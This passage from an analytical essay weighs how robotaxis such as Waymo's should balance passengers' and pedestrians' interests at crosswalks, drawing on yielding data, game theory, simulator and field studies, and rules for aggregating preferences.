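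A dozen failures to stop at one crosswalk show a problem, but not how common it was. Ionescu's summary doesn't include how many Waymos stopped or how human drivers behaved there. Human drivers did poorly at the zebra crossing that Schwartz and Gronier describe, where a third of pedestrians had to wait for vehicles that didn't give way.

Waymo made its cars more assertive in 2025. SFist reported that June that David Margines, a product director at the company, said engineers wanted passengers to arrive sooner and find the ride less frustrating. He also said that an assertive car is more predictable because it does what people expect of other drivers, and that the company's data showed the change had made the cars safer. SFist noted that it hadn't seen the data. In December, Chris Ludwick, another Waymo manager, told Bindley that the company had needed assertive driving to expand in a city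 as busy as San Francisco.

The argument about predictability is stronger for drivers than for pedestrians. A driver behind a Waymo benefits if it pulls away from a junction when a human driver would. A pedestrian may be able to predict that an assertive car won't slow down, but can then only wait. If the car is going to stop, braking early makes that easier to predict.

Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, liked the change. She had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car because her Waymo wouldn't go round it. She thought the newer cars handled as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes passed other cars so closely that it startled her. Marc Schreiber, the pedestrian whom a Waymo had surprised at a crosswalk, preferred the stricter driving. Cossette Drossler, another resident, didn't want to be stuck behind a car that makes a full stop on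 an empty street, but she didn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge when rolling through was safe. Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully.

More assertive driving hasn't ended complaints that the cars are too timid. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026), one reader described Waymos freezing or overreacting to minor obstacles and holding up traffic. The same car can be too timid around a traffic cone and too bold at a crosswalk, which is another reason not to describe its style with a single number.

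Fowler's test took place before the 2025 changes, so they can't have caused the failures he recorded. Determining whether the changes made yielding better or worse would require yielding counts from the same crosswalks before and after, along with counts for human drivers.

### Why few injuries and poor yielding can both be true

Waymo's injury record is much better documented. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian. The company estimates that human drivers would have had about 93 such crashes over the same distance, which would make Waymo's rate 93% lower.

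Waymo calculates the human figure from police records of crashes in the counties where it operates and official estimates of how far people drive there. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, and counts crashes regardless of fault. It also raises the human figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police.

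Without that last step, the human figure would be about 63 crashes, and Waymo's rate would still be 89% lower. Other limitations are harder to quantify. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, and the human figure includes crashes by drunk and distracted drivers. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. None of this seems likely to explain a thirteenfold difference. The cars still hit people, including a child outside a school, as KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports.

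These figures are consistent with Fowler's experience, because failing to yield rarely leads to a collision. When a Waymo drove past him, he was standing still and watching it. He lost some time and was annoyed, but crash databases don't record either. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the car, so it would also leave out a pedestrian who fell while jumping out of the way.

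An automated car's fast reactions may even encourage late braking. From 30 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in 5 metres. A human driver who needs a second to react travels another 8 metres first. An automated car that reacts almost at once can therefore get several metres closer to a pedestrian than a careful human driver could and still be able to stop. The pedestrian sees a close car that isn't slowing down, and can't see that the software has detected him or how quickly it can react.

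A company that judged its cars' driving style only by injuries would have no reason to change a style that makes pedestrians wait or feel unsafe but doesn't injure them. It would also need to measure how often its cars yield, how long pedestrians wait, and how safe they feel.

### The game of chicken

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) offers an argument against making cars too considerate. It analyses crosswalks using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people do. It compares crossing the road to a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both suffer badly if neither does.

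Suppose that giving way costs either side five seconds, and that a collision is as bad as losing a million. These numbers are only illustrative, but they give the game the right structure:

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian loses 0, car loses 5 | Both lose 1,000,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | Both lose 5 | Pedestrian loses 5, car loses 0 |

A pedestrian should wait if he expects the car to keep going and step out if he expects it to yield. Both outcomes are stable, meaning neither side could do better by changing its choice alone. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other.

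The pedestrian is never quite certain that the car will stop. By stepping out he saves five seconds but risks losing a million seconds, so it is worth doing only if the chance that the car won't stop is below 1 in 200,000. If he thinks that one human driver in 10,000 would fail to stop, stepping out has an expected loss of 100 seconds, and he waits. If he thinks an automated car would fail to stop only once in a million times, the expected loss is one second, and he steps out.

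This matches a result from Millard-Ball's model, reported in UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*. The pedestrian gave way to a conventional car but asserted himself against a self-driving one, because he knew that it would follow the law and wouldn't have a drunk or distracted driver. Millard-Ball thought this could make cities better for walking, but that people might be slower to adopt automated cars if pedestrians kept holding them up. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he imagined Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050.

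The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* points out that the argument assumes pedestrians can tell which cars are automated. If only one car in ten is automated and pedestrians can't tell it from the others, the expected penalty for stepping out is still about 90 seconds. But Waymo's cars are easy to recognise, so this deterrent is already weak in San Francisco.

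The game also suggests why a company might want its cars to brake late. If a car keeps its speed until someone commits to crossing, pedestrians are less sure that it will stop, and more of them wait. But the car still has to stop for anyone who steps out, so late braking doesn't deter people bold enough to do so. It shifts delay onto cautious pedestrians, such as an older person who needs more time to cross.

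### Whether people take advantage

So far, there is little sign that pedestrians in general exploit automated vehicles. Hulse tested Millard-Ball's prediction directly, and the results didn't support it. People in Greenwich didn't think pedestrians would be safer around the pods, and most moved aside for them. Gill and colleagues also cite research in which people waited longer to cross in front of self-driving vehicles than conventional ones. The game predicts that pedestrians will wait if they doubt that an automated car will stop, so these results count more against his assumption about what people believe than against his reasoning.

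Those beliefs may change. The pods were new to Greenwich, and Hulse warns that people could become bolder as they learn how automated vehicles behave. Yang's finding that pedestrians adapt over repeated encounters is consistent with this. Ludwick's comment that San Francisco's busy streets made assertive driving necessary is weak evidence about pedestrians. It could mean that people were taking advantage of the older, more polite cars, but the only examples he gave Bindley concerned traffic, such as a delivery truck blocking the lane.

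Some people test the cars on purpose. One man in Greenwich stayed in front of a pod, which had to follow him slowly until he shouted at it and let it through. In September 2026, Carscoops' *PSA* described a clip of a man hiding behind a pole and then jumping into the road in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. He kept trying to provoke it, and it stopped every time. A Jeep stuck behind the Cybercab had to change lanes to get past.

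Millard-Ball's model is about pedestrians trying to save time, which these men weren't doing. The incidents show that one person can hold up a robotaxi, its passengers and the traffic behind it, but they are too few to show how often this happens. A more assertive driving style would do little to prevent it, since the man in the Cybercab incident wanted to see whether the car would brake. If testing cars this way became common, cities could treat the few people who do it like anyone else who obstructs traffic, without making other pedestrians wait longer at the kerb.

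## Do occupants and pedestrians want different things?

When a car stops for a pedestrian, the passenger and the pedestrian experience the same manoeuvre, but researchers usually ask only one of them about it. If researchers ask pedestrians about one car and passengers about another, the answers can't show whether they disagree about the same manoeuvre. A few studies ask about both experiences of the same encounter, often by having each participant take both roles.

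### The same stop from the pavement and from the cabin

In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, Bellet, Laurent and colleagues (2022) had 40 people judge eight ways of stopping for a pedestrian. Half were young drivers (average age 25) and half were elderly drivers (average age about 67). As pedestrians, they wore a virtual-reality headset and stood beside a street without a crosswalk. As passengers, they sat in the driver's seat of a simulator that could move slightly. They rated the safety of each stop from 0 to 100.

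The car stopped either 5 metres or 2 metres from the pedestrian, and braked in one of four ways:

- It braked evenly over 28 metres.
- It braked hard and then gently, which might help a pedestrian notice that it was yielding.
- It braked gently and then hard, which might be more comfortable for a passenger.
- It braked as hard as a real car can, over only 8 metres, like an automatic emergency brake.

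The experiment did not reveal a conflict between pedestrians and passengers, though the second pattern might suit pedestrians and the third might suit passengers. When the car stopped 5 metres away, all three non-emergency patterns scored above 80 from both positions. Both age groups also thought it safer to stop at 5 metres than at 2, in both roles.

The young participants gave similar ratings as pedestrians and as occupants, but the elderly participants' ratings differed between the two roles, most of all for emergency braking. When the car stopped 5 metres away, they rated emergency braking at 67 as pedestrians and 31 as occupants. When it stopped 2 metres away, the difference was 22 points.

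Bellet and colleagues think that elderly pedestrians have trouble seeing how abruptly a car brakes, although they feel it when they are on board. If so, their ratings differ between the two roles more because of what they perceive than because of what they want. Training a car on these ratings could lead it to treat late, hard braking as acceptable to elderly pedestrians, who are among the people most likely to be badly hurt if the braking fails.

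In a second set of trials, the car also showed symbols on its front and projected a crosswalk onto the road. The difference between elderly and young pedestrians' ratings of the closest emergency stop fell from 15 points to 10. But everyone did the trials without these signals first, so practice may explain some of the change.

In *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2024) used a real automated car on a Spanish university campus to compare the two stops in the crosswalk example, which begin 40 and 20 metres away. Thirty-two people took part in pairs, with one riding while the other crossed, and then swapped roles. In the first run the car didn't stop, so that pedestrians wouldn't assume it would yield.

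In half of the other runs, a light strip on the bumper turned green when the car started braking, and a screen inside showed that the car had detected the pedestrian. Pedestrians rated their confidence that the car would yield, and passengers rated their confidence in the car, both from 1 to 7. The published answers give these averages:

| Stop | Pedestrians | Passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Early, no displays | 5.3 | 5.9 |
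| Late, no displays | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Early, with displays | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Late, with displays | 5.3 | 5.5 |

Passengers were significantly more confident in the early stop than in the late one, with or without the displays. For pedestrians, this difference was significant only with the light strip. The difference was clearer in their behaviour. When the car braked early, they stepped into its lane while it was further away, whether or not the light was on. The light made them more confident in the late stop but didn't make them cross sooner.

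Occupants and pedestrians therefore both favoured the early stop. But even the late stop scored above the middle of the scale, so many participants may have found it acceptable. The experiment also can't separate the effect of timing from that of braking force, because the early stop was always gentler.

### Riding in a car and sharing the road with it

Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, designed a car that follows the drivers around it when they all do the same thing, and compared it with one that ignores such patterns. They asked people which car they would ride in and which they would share the road with. In their second survey, participants watched videos of three situations. The car that follows others moved over for an ambulance because everyone else did, went a little over the speed limit to keep up with traffic, and followed three cars off the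 motorway when it should have stayed on.

Despite the wrong exit, 83% would rather ride in the car that followed others, and 91% would rather share the road with it. The reported statistics imply only about twelve participants, so these percentages are probably ten and eleven people. One person preferred to ride in the ordinary car but share the road with the other one. Landolfi and Dragan suggest that this person liked other drivers to follow the rules but was tempted to break them.

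The result shows that one style can appeal to people in both roles. It is weak evidence about crosswalks, because the people outside the car were other drivers, and most of what the car did for them also suited its passengers. Participants also said that they would feel less judged by other drivers if they were in the car that followed the traffic, so passengers may care how their car treats people even when they gain nothing else from it. Izquierdo and colleagues cite an analysis of public videos in which passengers had to apologise for an automated vehicle's behaviour.

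Long, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians*, surveyed 161 people who rode an automated shuttle in Dunedin, Florida, in 2022. The shuttle's top speed was 20 km/h, and it often braked abruptly, sometimes for grass or branches sticking into the road. Before and after a ride of at least ten minutes, people said how comfortable they would feel as a rider, as a pedestrian near the shuttle, and as a driver sharing the road with it.

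Before riding the shuttle, more people expected to be uncomfortable as pedestrians or drivers than as riders, but afterwards more were uncomfortable as riders or drivers than as pedestrians. Long and colleagues suggest that the shuttle's readiness to stop reassured people about walking near it, but jolted those on board and put the drivers behind at risk. That would be a real conflict between occupants and pedestrians, but in their statistical models, people who experienced more abrupt braking were more likely to become negative about the shuttle in all three roles.

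The survey by Long and colleagues is good evidence that abrupt braking bothers people in every role, but not of which role it bothers most. They conclude that it harmed attitudes most when people answered as drivers, and estimate its effect on the chance of a more negative attitude at 87% for drivers, 27% for riders and 25% for pedestrians. But the coefficients in the same models are largest for riders and smallest for drivers. Each additional abrupt brake multiplied the odds of a worse attitude, compared with an unchanged one, by about 7.3 for riders, 2.2 for pedestrians and 1.9 for drivers.

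It is also weaker evidence about pedestrians and drivers than about riders, because everyone answered after riding the shuttle rather than after crossing in front of it or driving behind it.

### What passengers feel when someone crosses

Passengers can also care about a pedestrian's safety for the pedestrian's own sake. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, 32 people rode through a bend to a stop sign in a moving simulator and rated their comfort. The car drove in a calm or a dynamic style, and a pedestrian crossed in half of the conditions. The car braked the same way whether or not anyone was there, and only waited longer when someone crossed.

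In the calm driving style, the pedestrian's presence did not significantly change how far passengers' comfort fell. In the dynamic style, it roughly doubled the fall and produced the worst discomfort of the experiment. Since the braking felt the same with or without the pedestrian, passengers were presumably reacting to what would happen if the car failed to stop. Some said they trusted the car more after seeing it brake in good time for the pedestrian.

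The experiment may exaggerate this concern. Before the later rides, the researchers falsely told participants that the car might hit the pedestrian. They also excluded one participant who gave unrealistic ratings and remarked that it was normal for a car to "nudge" a pedestrian. Excluding this participant was reasonable for a study of comfort, but a study of conflict would need to include passengers who care less about the pedestrian.

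In Stange and colleagues' simulator, the participants who pressed a button to make the car brake also wanted to avoid any sense of risk to the person crossing. They preferred braking to start when the car was 4.7 seconds away at 30 km/h and 4.5 seconds away at 50 km/h. The latest they accepted was 3.3 and 3.0 seconds away, respectively. Pedestrians rarely accept gaps of less than two seconds, so a car that brakes within its passengers' limit will usually start braking while many pedestrians would still consider crossing.

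Stange and colleagues had each person try both front seats, because someone without a steering wheel might feel less in control and want the car to brake sooner. The seat made no significant difference to perceived risk or to when people wanted the car to brake. The average times were similar to those from the team's earlier work, which included the junction study *Please stop now, automated vehicle!* and tests in a real vehicle. So passengers' wish for early braking doesn't seem to depend on which seat they are in or on the particular simulator.

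This depends on occupants seeing the pedestrian. Participants in both experiments were watching the road, so the results may not apply to an occupant who is reading.

### When each side would rather give way

Occupants and pedestrians can also disagree because both are being considerate. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) surveyed people online about an automated golf cart in a shopping mall or airport, randomly assigning 57 to answer as pedestrians and 59 as passengers. In one sketched situation, the cart came up behind someone walking, with other pedestrians on the left and traffic pylons on the right.

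The passengers mostly wanted the cart to stay behind the pedestrians. They thought this was safest, and that a cart shouldn't rely on people getting out of its way. The pedestrians mostly chose to move to the right and let it pass. Several said the cart would make them anxious if it stayed behind them, and others worried about being hit.

A cart that learned only from its passengers would follow pedestrians patiently, and the person in front would feel chased. One that learned from pedestrians' movements might infer that they were happy to step aside, when some of them were trying to get away from it. The people who moved aside for the pods in Greenwich may also have been trying to get away. Following patiently, though gentler, may be worse for the pedestrian, and the cart could help by dropping further back.

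The survey used sketches, so nobody felt the cart behind them or lost any time. In another situation, where the cart had room to pass a single pedestrian, passengers thought passing on the right was safer than waiting for the person to clear the path. The pedestrians' ratings didn't differ significantly. Passengers' willingness to wait therefore depends on whether they can see a reason for it.

### Where the two sides agree and conflict

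Sorted by what the vehicle does, the results look like this:

| Behaviour | Occupants | Pedestrians | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes early and gently for someone they can see | More confident | Cross sooner | Agreement |
| Brakes at the last moment, as hard as it can | Elderly people feel unsafe | Elderly people feel fairly safe if it stops 5 metres away | Conflict, perhaps from misjudging the braking |
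| Brakes abruptly again and again | Attitudes worsen sharply | Attitudes worsen less | Partial conflict |
| Follows someone walking | Willing to wait if there is no room to pass | Anxious, and would rather move aside | Conflict |

The table omits waiting time because these studies didn't measure how much a delay mattered to passengers or pedestrians. Waiting time seems to be the most obvious source of conflict, since saving the pedestrian time often delays the passenger by the same amount. But early braking can save time for both if the pedestrian responds to it.

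Suppose the car starts braking 40 metres from the crosswalk, and a pedestrian steps out 2.4 seconds later and takes 2.7 seconds to cross its lane. He has cleared the lane 5.1 seconds after braking began. The car is then still 9 metres from the crosswalk and moving at 14 km/h, so it can speed up gently and pass at about 6.9 seconds without stopping.

If the car waits until it is 20 metres away, the pedestrian clears the lane 7.5 seconds after the car passed the 40-metre point. By then the car has stopped and has to pull away again. Both the pedestrian and the occupant lose time compared with the early stop.

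The advantage disappears if the pedestrian waits for the car to stop completely. It also disappears if the person at the kerb doesn't want to cross, because the passenger then loses time and nobody gains. Better predictions of who wants to cross would remove some of the conflict, although Fowler's experience with Waymos shows how such predictions can go wrong.

### Whether a calm style serves everyone

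The evidence suggests that early, gentle braking at a crosswalk suits both passengers, who feel safer, and pedestrians, who find it easier to cross. A calm driving style usually also includes low speed, long gaps and a readiness to stop, but there is weaker evidence that these suit both groups.

The Florida shuttle was so slow that drivers kept overtaking it. When overtaken, it braked sharply and waited until the other vehicle was far away, so its low speed made the ride rougher. During the survey, the shuttle was in a rear-end collision just after braking abruptly. Nobody was hurt, but all four participants on board became more negative, both as riders and as drivers.

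Passengers don't always prefer the defensive style either. The facial-recognition paper cites a simulator experiment by Peintner and colleagues in which pedestrians crossed in front of a car that drove either defensively or aggressively. Participants' preferences depended on the type of crossing. However, the simulator didn't move, so they couldn't feel the harder braking.

Most of the studies also leave out the main reasons for wanting a car to drive less calmly. Their participants paid no fare and gained nothing from arriving sooner. When researchers ask only about safety or confidence, stopping early has an obvious advantage, and the answers don't reflect the time it adds. On a trip with 20 crosswalks, stopping early at every one could add 48 seconds. Many passengers might accept that delay for the sake of pedestrians, but nobody in these experiments had to make that choice. Waymo has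 made its cars more assertive, partly so that passengers arrive sooner.

Drivers behind the car are missing from the crosswalk experiments too. Izquierdo and colleagues chose a quiet road so that no queue would form. On a busy street, a car that slows for everyone near the kerb delays drivers behind it who can't see why, and some of them may overtake just as a pedestrian steps out.

The wrong exit in Landolfi and Dragan's videos is the closest any of these studies came to testing whether passengers would accept inconvenience for a more considerate driving style. Participants rated the car lower in that scene but still preferred it overall. However, watching the mistake on video didn't delay them, so this is weak evidence that passengers would put up with real delays.

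### What a decisive experiment would measure

A better experiment would put a passenger, a pedestrian and the driver of a following car in the same real encounters, and ask each of them separately which stop they preferred and whether each stop was acceptable. The pedestrian should actually cross, and some passengers should be reading.

The researchers would need to vary when the car starts braking separately from how hard it brakes. For example, it could brake early and firmly to walking pace and then roll up to the line. If pedestrians liked this as much as an early, gentle stop, they would mainly be responding to the timing. If passengers disliked it, the two groups would disagree about how hard the car should brake but not about when it should start.

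Researchers would also need to give participants a reason to care about delay. They could offer some passengers and some pedestrians a cash bonus that shrank with every second of delay, and record how many seconds each person lost. Otherwise, the experiment would have the same main weakness as the existing ones.

The most useful result would be the range of stops each side accepts. Stange and colleagues measured the latest point at which passengers accepted braking, which averaged 27 metres away at 30 km/h, but nobody has asked pedestrians for the equivalent distance in the same encounter. If pedestrians also accepted 27 metres, braking at or before that point would satisfy both average limits. If pedestrians needed the car to brake at least 35 metres away and hurried passengers refused to let it brake more than 30 metres away, no stop would satisfy both.

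What occupants and pedestrians want may also change with experience, so the same people should repeat the encounter over several weeks. Pedestrians might learn to trust a car that stops late, or passengers might lose patience when it stops early.

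## How much weight each group's preferences should get

If no way of stopping is acceptable to both hurried passengers and nervous pedestrians, somebody has to decide whose preferences take priority. Even if several ways are acceptable to both, the car still has to use one of them. Engineers can make these choices openly by setting a rule for combining people's preferences, or they can let the outcome depend on whatever data they happen to collect.

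Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a crosswalk and the law allows an approaching car three options. The scores below are invented and cover each person's delay, discomfort, unease and any risk of injury, with higher scores being worse. If the car keeps its speed, the occupant's score is 0 and the pedestrian's is 6. If it slows a little, so that the pedestrian can cross if he is quick, both scores are 2. If it stops, the occupant's score is 5 and the pedestrian's is 0.

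| Rule | Keep speed | Ease off | Stop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two costs | 6 | 4 | 5 | Ease off |
| Count the occupant three times | 6 | 8 | 15 | Keep speed |
| Allow no cost to the pedestrian | Ruled out | Ruled out | 5 | Stop |
| Minimise the worst-off person's cost | 6 | 2 | 5 | Ease off |
| Add the costs with five pedestrians waiting | 30 | 12 | 5 | Stop |

Each person's preferences are the same in every row, so better data on them wouldn't settle which rule to use. The car's choice is also quite sensitive to the weights. With one occupant and one pedestrian, the car eases off only if the occupant's weight is between two-thirds of the pedestrian's and twice the pedestrian's.

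### What the rules take for granted

Adding costs makes sense only if a cost of 2 means the same for both people. Learned costs may not meet this condition, because they also reflect how consistently each person answers. If the pedestrian answered more consistently, the car might learn costs of 12, 4 and 0 for him instead of 6, 2 and 0. The sums would then be 12, 6 and 5, and the car would stop, although he minds waiting no more than before.

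Engineers could rescale the costs so that everyone's best option scores 0 and their worst scores 1. In the example, the car would still ease off. But rescaling assumes that everyone's worst option is equally bad. If stopping cost the occupant only 0.5 instead of 5, and easing off cost her 0.2, her rescaled costs would be the same as before, and the car would ease off to spare her the slight annoyance of stopping.

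A better approach might be to ask people who have experienced both roles, as the participants in some of the crosswalk experiments had, whether it was worse to be the passenger in a hard stop or the pedestrian whom the car made wait. That would give an exchange rate between the two roles for each participant. Applying the average rate to everyone still assumes that people are fairly similar, but that is a weaker assumption than treating two unrelated scales as equal.

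Minimising the worst-off person's cost also requires comparing people, to identify who is worst off. Only the rule that allows no cost to the pedestrian avoids comparisons, and it does so by ignoring the occupant. Under that rule, the car would stop even if it had to brake hard enough to injure her, at a cost of 50.

The rules also differ on whether the number of people in each group matters. When the car adds up everyone's losses, two pedestrians are enough to make it stop instead of slowing slightly. With three occupants and one pedestrian, it keeps its speed, just as it would if a single occupant's loss were counted three times. An empty robotaxi stops, because nobody on board loses anything.

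The worst-off rule has the same result however many people are waiting. With five pedestrians, it makes the car ease off, which leaves the occupant 3 points better off and the pedestrians 10 points worse off in total. That seems wrong when each person stands to lose a few seconds. The rule is easier to defend when one person faces a serious danger and the others a slight inconvenience, because otherwise enough slight inconveniences could add up to outweigh the danger.

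Another assumption is that risk and delay belong on the same scale. The US Department of Transportation, for example, uses a value of $11.6 million per life. If an occupant's time is worth $20 an hour, saving her 2.4 seconds is worth about 1.3 cents, the same as avoiding a one in 870 million chance of death. A car that used these figures would accept any smaller added risk of death to a pedestrian to save her that time.

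The risk is tiny, but the official value is based on what people will pay to make themselves safer, and here one person saves time while another bears the risk. Someone who objects to that exchange can first set a limit on risk, then let the car trade only delay and comfort within that limit.

### People who did not choose the risk

There are good reasons to give pedestrians extra weight. Unlike the occupant, they didn't choose the car, and they get nothing from the trip in return for its risks. If the pedestrian's costs counted twice, the sums in the example would be 12, 6 and 5, and the car would stop.

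One objection is that this can count a pedestrian's greater risk of serious injury twice. He is more likely than an occupant to be badly hurt in a collision, but his cost of 6 should already reflect that. The distinction between people who chose the risk and people who didn't is also unclear. A disabled passenger may have no other way to travel, and a pedestrian may be waiting for a robotaxi himself.

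Another objection to giving pedestrians extra weight is that most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians. Someone who rides once and crosses once a day loses 4 points if every car eases off and 5 if every car stops. If the extra weight made cars stop instead of easing off, she would be worse off overall.

This argument works only for people who split their time fairly evenly. Someone who crosses three times for every ride loses 8 points if cars ease off and 5 if they stop. Children and people who can't afford robotaxis probably cross much more often than they ride, if they ride at all. Equal weights therefore suit frequent riders better than people who mostly walk past the cars.

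On balance, the case for extra protection is much stronger for risk than for delay. A two-second delay is about as bad for a pedestrian as for a passenger, whether or not the pedestrian chose it. The pedestrian has a stronger complaint if he faces a higher chance of injury so that a stranger can arrive sooner, and limiting that risk addresses the complaint more directly than giving his preferences more weight.

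### Scoring how satisfied each group is

Instead of adding costs, a car could check that nobody is too unhappy. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, tried this on a simulated car stuck behind a cyclist on a narrow road where it may not use the opposite lane. Their software continually estimates how satisfied three parties are, from 0 to 1:

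- The policymaker's score is 1 while the car stays on its own side of the centre line.
- The cyclist's score falls when the car is within 8 metres, and falls further once it has been that close for more than five seconds.
- The driver, who wants to arrive soon, loses patience after ten seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist.

Beyond each limit, the score shrinks exponentially:

score = exp(−0.2 × amount beyond the limit)

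After 15 seconds close behind the cyclist, for example, the driver is five seconds beyond the limit and has a score of exp(−1), or 0.37. If anyone's score drops below 0.7, the car looks for a new path, and the software can temporarily reduce the penalty for entering the forbidden lane.

Without this supervision, the car followed the cyclist, stopping and starting, and reached its goal in 35 seconds. The policymaker's score stayed at 1, the cyclist's gradually declined and the driver's fell to zero. With supervision, the driver's score dropped below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The car then overtook the cyclist, briefly using the opposite lane, and reached the goal in 18 seconds. The cyclist's and policymaker's scores dipped as it passed, and all three scores were back at 1 afterwards.

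The simulation shows that the method can get a car out of a deadlock, but not that overtaking was the right decision. The car can use the threshold to detect that somebody is dissatisfied, but not to decide whose dissatisfaction matters most, a question Suryana and colleagues leave to future work. In this case, the planner searched for a new path because the driver was impatient, and it relaxed the traffic rule because the researchers had allowed it to.

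The formulas also contain value judgements. The policymaker formula still gives 0.82 to a car one metre over the centre line, and the score falls below 0.7 only when the car is about 1.8 metres over. A real policymaker might give both positions a zero if crossing the line is prohibited. The researchers based their time and distance limits on studies of cyclists and drivers, but no cyclist, driver or policymaker rated the car's behaviour.

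The crosswalk example shows when such a threshold helps. If both people accept a penalty of up to 2 points, easing off is the only option that passes. If they accept only 1 point, every option fails, and the car needs another rule.

### Putting weights on the groups

The same team added explicit weights in a companion study, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025). They scored four plans for a car behind a cyclist travelling at 5 km/h. The car could overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. Each plan's score was the weighted sum of the three parties' satisfaction.

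With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. The smallest gap presumably won because it satisfied the driver and took the car less far over the line than the wider gaps did. Equal weighting sounds fair to everyone, but here it made the car pass close to the most vulnerable person in the scene. Small changes in the weights could also make the car switch abruptly from one plan to another.

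To discourage anyone from ignoring a group, the researchers multiply each plan's score by a balance factor, which is 1 when the weights are equal and falls to zero when any group has no weight. Engineers can use the factor to spot lopsided weights. But it depends only on the weights, so for any given weights above zero, it changes every plan's score by the same proportion and can't change which plan ranks first. Suryana and colleagues don't say what the right weights are. They also point out that a police officer might judge lane-keeping as pass or fail, whereas their formula scores it by degree.

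Experts are one possible source of weights. Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, has since discussed the 18 experts' unpublished ranking of the passenger, the cyclist and the road policymaker, and their reasons for it.

A ranking of the groups doesn't determine their weights. Someone who ranks the pedestrian above the occupant might give the pedestrian a weight of 1.1, which makes the car in the crosswalk example slow down, or 2, which makes it stop. Experts who put the cyclist first may have been ranking safety above punctuality, since the researchers told them that the cyclist wanted a safe distance and the passenger wanted to reach the office on time. They might have answered differently if the passenger had been the one in danger.

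### Letting people vote

Weights could also come from the people on the road at the time. *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives* (Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo, 2023) simulated this for a traffic light where two one-way roads cross. One controller learned to minimise the number of times cars stop, and another learned to minimise waiting. Every five seconds, the approaching drivers voted for one aim or the other, and the votes set the weights for the next decision.

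The controller that minimised stops never changed the lights, so the cars on one road never stopped and those on the other waited forever. Giving stops and waiting equal weights in a single reward function led to much the same result. Voting avoided this, and setting the weights in proportion to the votes generally worked better than letting the majority decide everything.

As the stuck road shows, choosing the lowest total cost can put the burden on the same people every time, a problem that isn't visible in a single encounter. At a busy crosswalk, an older pedestrian might let car after car go by. A car could take account of the costs he has already borne. If an earlier car added 6 points to his total by keeping its speed, his running totals for the three options are 12, 8 and 6, and the car now stops under the worst-off rule.

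At a crosswalk, voting would count people but not how strongly they feel, so under majority rule three mildly impatient passengers would outvote one frightened pedestrian. The pedestrian would also need some way to vote before the car arrived. Korecki and colleagues assume that drivers vote honestly and that the two aims are comparable enough to vote on. Their simulation had no pedestrians, and half the drivers preferred one aim and half the other.

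### Cars that people approve of but would not buy

People may not want to ride in a car that uses the weights the public endorses. The best-known evidence comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which reports six online surveys of between 182 and 451 Americans each. The surveys were about crashes in which a car must kill either its passenger or people on the road.

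In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, people imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more lives. In a further survey, people gave the car that would sacrifice its passengers the same number of points for its morality as for being a car they wanted others to have, but fewer points as a car they would buy themselves.

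Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want others to own the car that they don't want themselves. The usual remedy is a law that applies to everyone. But most respondents opposed such a law, and the median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 without the law to 21 with it. The researchers warn that regulation could lead to more deaths than it prevented if it delayed the switch to safer cars.

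The surveys offer little support for giving pedestrians extra weight. Only 23% of respondents approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian. If people thought pedestrians should count for more because they hadn't chosen the risk, more would probably have approved. Respondents may also have disliked a car deliberately swerving to kill someone, so the result doesn't rule out support for extra weight in less drastic cases.

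It is unclear how much of this applies to everyday driving. Suryana and colleagues cite critics who argue that cars will rarely, if ever, face such stark choices, but constantly make small trade-offs between pedestrians' safety and traffic flow. In everyday driving, a car can also ease off, which isn't an option in a crash dilemma. And someone who refuses to buy a car that might kill her could still be happy with one that sometimes delays her by five seconds.

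The structure of the dilemma does carry over. Suppose that everyone rides once and crosses once a day, with the costs from the crosswalk example:

| Her own car | Other cars | Her daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | Keep their speed | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| Eases off | Ease off | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Keeps its speed | Ease off | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Eases off | Keep their speed | 2 + 6 = 8 |

Whatever other cars do, she loses 2 fewer points if her own keeps its speed. If everyone reasons this way, each person loses 6 points a day instead of 4. A company that sells considerate driving could therefore lose customers to one that doesn't, even if every customer would prefer that all cars in the city drove considerately.

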